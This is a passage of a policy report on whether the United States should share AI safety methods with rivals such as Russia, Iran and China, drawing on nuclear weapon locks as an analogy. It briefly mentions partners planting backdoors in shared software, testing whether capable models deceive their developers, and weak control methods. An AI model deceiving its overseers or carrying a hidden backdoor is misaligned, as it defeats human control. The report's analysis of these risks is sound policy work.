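Sharing therefore reduces exposure only if *a* is greater than *b*. In the first example, the safeguard took 9 months (3 + 6) and the ability took 12, so the safeguard arrived first. If a joint project saved one month on the safeguard and five on the ability, the safeguard would take 8 months and the ability 7, creating a month of exposure. But if the developer has already downloaded a model with the ability, *b* is zero and any help with the safeguard reduces exposure.

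Safer systems may also encourage people to take more risks with them. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which can lead drivers to go faster. Suppose an army uses an AI system a million times a year and it causes two accidents in every 100,000 uses, or 20 a year. If better safety methods halve the accident rate but the army responds by using the system three times as often, the total rises to 30. This concern is weaker for a government that is going to deploy AI widely anyway, as Russia's government plans to do.

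Sharing safety knowledge can also reveal how the giver's own defences work. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute for handling this. Evaluators would be as open as possible about their methods but withhold test data on weapons and cyberattacks, as well as insights into how people defeat safeguards.

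Withholding direct preference optimisation for fear of helping censors would not stop Sber and T-Tech, which already use it. There is a stronger case for withholding methods that Russia lacks. For example, an army that can't trust an autonomous weapon to obey orders has a reason to keep a soldier in charge of it, and a reliable method of control would remove that reason.

### Four risks and four areas of research

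Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes two RAND researchers, argue that the balance depends on the kind of research. They describe four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. The work could make AI more capable everywhere or help the rival catch up. It could also expose secrets unrelated to AI, since studying how AI might attack a country's infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. Finally, a hostile partner could plant a backdoor (a hidden flaw) in shared software or misuse shared computers.

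The group then considers how far these risks apply to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main dangers | Suitable for rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a partner plants a backdoor | More suitable |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and who should hear about it | A country shapes the standard to favour its own companies | More suitable |
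| Infrastructure | Sharing testing software or a computing cluster | A partner uses it for capability research or sabotages it | Less suitable |
| Evaluations | Testing together what a model can do | Tests reveal secrets or ways of getting more out of a model | Less suitable |

Verification tools are good candidates for sharing because they mostly confirm claims that the parties have already made. Proving how much computation went into a model, for example, doesn't improve the model. Inspectors might see too much, but governments can limit what they see. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Developing the tools in public, with large rewards for finding flaws, would make a backdoor harder to hide.

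Protocols mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form, so sharing them reveals few secrets. Examples include standards for protecting model weights from theft and safety frameworks, in which companies say what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous.

Evaluations are a harder case because testers try to find the most a model can do. One way to do this, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved performance on many tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives a developer who wants that ability a way to measure progress. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out such work, but they suggest less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. They also point out that testing in many languages especially needs international help.

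*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, draws on the work of Bucknall and colleagues. It lists verification, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where cooperation could benefit everyone. This is a more optimistic view of evaluations than Bucknall and colleagues took, though it refers only to "certain" evaluations.

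Bucknall and colleagues compare risks and leave the benefits to later research, so an area can score well without doing much for safety. They also don't rate alignment training or interpretability as separate areas, although both are central to safety know-how.

### Beyond the United States and China

The paper's main case is the United States and China, which have far more existing cooperation to build on than the United States and Russia. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, and in November 2024 the two countries' leaders agreed to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control.

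Sharing safety knowledge with developers in Russia, Iran and North Korea is less likely to advance the frontier much, because they are too far behind. RAND's warning that even a few months' lead could matter applies mainly to China. But Russia could use a better model against Ukraine without overtaking anyone. The risk of sabotage or theft is highest with North Korea, given its covert remote workers, but the UN ban on scientific cooperation already rules out most joint projects with it.

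Verification is also less useful here because none of the three countries has an AI agreement with the United States that would need inspectors. Iran has spent two decades in dispute with nuclear inspectors, and North Korea expelled them in 2009.

Protocols are a better fit, at least for Russia, whose government is still writing the rules for its values check and could adopt a published protocol without a foreign partner. But a protocol can't replace a tester who knows when to distrust a good result.

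Russian and Iranian developers could gain most from help with evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues rate as one of the riskier areas. But much of what they lack is not secret. HarmBench is public, and T-Tech could run it on T-pro without learning anything about American infrastructure. Riskier cooperation is necessary only to test the strongest models, which none of the three countries has built yet.

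### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links (PALs), devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. American leaders wanted PALs on their own weapons to stop an officer, a terrorist or an ally's soldiers from using one without permission. They also had reason to want them on Soviet weapons, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could destroy American cities.

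In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech. Bucknall and colleagues say sharing was possible because both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

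The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined this and later cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ding found that a successful transfer depends on the complexity of the technology and on trust. A government can share a simple device on paper, because a drawing shows the principle and reveals little else. More complex safety technology requires engineers from both sides to work closely together, which risks exposing sensitive information, so their governments have to trust them to know what to leave out. Later American locks, for example, were built deep into the warhead, so explaining one in detail would mean explaining part of the bomb.

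After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together for years to secure nuclear material. The two countries were no longer enemies, and their engineers could visit one another's sites. Relations worsened after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and at the end of that year Russia told the United States that it would stop accepting most American help with this work.

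Attempts to share with China and Pakistan were less successful. RAND attributes this partly to a lack of earlier contact between specialists, although other circumstances tended to favour sharing. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness. Pakistani officials reportedly feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their warheads. A Russian company could have the same worry about an American safety tool, although it can inspect the code if the tool is open-source.

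Contact between specialists also has to be maintained. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, reports that their rivalry has since derailed official cooperation. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

Under Ding's distinction, a guardrail model or a recipe for training refusals belongs with the early locks. HiveTraceLab built its Russian guardrail from published material, without any reported help from the foreign companies whose work it used. Testing whether a very capable model is deceiving its developers is more like the later locks. The tester needs to know how the company trained the model and which results look suspicious, and a company would have to trust a foreign colleague a great deal to explain that. Collins's laser and sapphire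 cases support the same distinction. A government that might want to give this kind of help in an emergency should let specialists meet beforehand, even if they discuss nothing secret.

### How far the analogy holds

A lock on a bomb prevents its use without making it more powerful. Request filters and guardrail models similarly restrict how an AI model is used without improving it. Alignment training is different because it changes the model itself, so developers who learn how to do it often get a more useful model as well as a safer one.

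The United States also had a lock that worked. Nobody has an equally dependable way to control a very capable AI system. A government that shares today's methods may therefore give its rival false confidence, and should at least share the evidence of where those methods fail.

The nuclear analogy fits some kinds of safety better than others. Soviet leaders wanted to stop their own officers from using weapons without orders, so they had a reason to adopt a lock regardless of who invented it. The Russian and Iranian governments have the same reason to want AI systems that obey them, but much less reason to stop a chatbot from helping a stranger attack another country. The nuclear precedent is therefore a stronger case for sharing methods that prevent loss of control than for sharing methods that prevent misuse, although an army would also find methods of control the most valuable.

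Secret diplomacy was enough to share nuclear locks because only a few governments had the weapons. Dangerous AI could come from dozens of companies and institutes, some of them unknown to the government that wants to help, so publication is the only practical way to reach them all.

### Membership of international bodies

Governments could also pass on safety knowledge through international organisations. Russia and Iran take part in several that deal with AI safety, but not in the one closest to the technical work.

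| Body or declaration in 2026 | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | No | No | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | One expert | One expert | No expert |
| New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding member | Founding member | Not among the members named publicly |

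The network in the first row was formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is also outside it. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for independent evaluators, which covers choosing tests, getting the best performance from a model and keeping results comparable. AISI links to the guidance on its public website, so a tester in Moscow can read it but can't ask its writers about anything it omits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports a criticism that also applies here, that relying on a club of advanced states can deepen the divide between members and everyone else.

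The UN panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists their countries. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained, objecting that the Russian expert had close links to Russian institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank.

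The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists Russia, Iran, China and the United States among those that endorsed the declaration in February. Countries could endorse it without agreeing to much, because the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs refers to voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles and doesn't oblige anyone to test a model.

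China set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July. Russia was among the 29 countries that signed its founding agreement on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 стран подписали соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества* (2026). Iran's ambassador signed on 31 July, according to HispanTV's *Irán se suma como fundador de la Organización Mundial de IA* (2026). The organisation's stated aims include developing AI safely, but it is too new to have a record of technical safety work.

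### What each option would give away

Governments, companies and foundations could help in several ways, most of which don't require them to trust the Russian, Iranian or North Korean government.

| Option | Who benefits most | What the giver gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep publishing | Anyone who can read the papers, including North Korean specialists | Little beyond what is already public |
| Release tools with Russian and Persian documentation | Students and small teams | Test questions that developers could train on |
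| Exempt safety papers from sanctions rules | Researchers at listed institutes such as AIRI | Some of the pressure that sanctions create |
| Fund emigrants | The emigrants and their new laboratories | Money, and some skill if they teach people at home |
| Work through China | Users of Chinese models in Russia and Iran | Possibly capability methods, to America's strongest rival |
| Work through the UN | Officials and other non-specialists | Very little |

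Publication should remain the default, with the exceptions that Canada's institute suggests. No one can withhold a paper from Russia alone, and withholding it from everyone would also hurt safety researchers elsewhere.

Translating documentation would help less than it once did, because language models now translate well. It would be more useful to release tests that native speakers have checked in Russian, Persian and smaller languages such as Tajik and Bashkir. One Chinese model refused very few harmful requests in those smaller languages. The release should include an open-weight model to grade the answers, so that researchers in Moscow and Tehran don't have to rely on OpenAI's. Keeping some questions private would reveal whether a developer had trained on the published ones.

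An exemption for safety papers would require someone to decide which papers qualify, and some, like AIRI's study of reasoning features, could count as either safety or capability research. The exemption would also give researchers a reason to describe all their work as safety research. It would be easier for OFAC to allow peer review and presentation of any paper intended for open publication, as it did for most ordinary publishing with Iran in 2004. Capability researchers would benefit too, but *cadrille* shows that their methods spread even when a conference rejects the paper.

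Funders who support emigrants help Russian safety work most by paying them to supervise students who are still in Russia. Funders should let the students decide whether to take the legal risks of foreign contact and should not publish the students' names.

Safety knowledge would spread most widely through China. Many Russian businesses already run Qwen, so if Alibaba improved its refusals in Russian, they would get the improvement with their next download, without having to care about safety or deal with an American. Alibaba would benefit commercially from better performance in Russian and Persian, which makes it a more willing partner than a company with nothing to sell in those markets. But the improvement might not survive local retraining, and it would do little to reduce deception.

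This route still raises RAND's concern about strengthening China. RAND prefers to discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, where it thinks the United States could learn from China's experience. Chinese officials and scholars may see such caution as harmful. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) says that export controls and "technological blockades" have deepened distrust and weakened cooperation. A joint project to test whether models refuse harmful requests in Persian would be a modest first step, since it needs no advanced chips or weapons secrets.

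China could also teach safety directly. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Iranians may be eligible, but it is unclear from the promise how many places, if any, will cover safety testing. If the courses teach only how to build and use models, they will widen the gap between capability and safety.

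The UN panel will mostly summarise existing research, so governments risk little by contributing to it. Its reports could help an official in Iran or North Korea understand why testing AI systems for deception matters, which might create some demand for the methods. An engineer who already wants to run such a test would learn more from a week with someone who has done it than from the reports.
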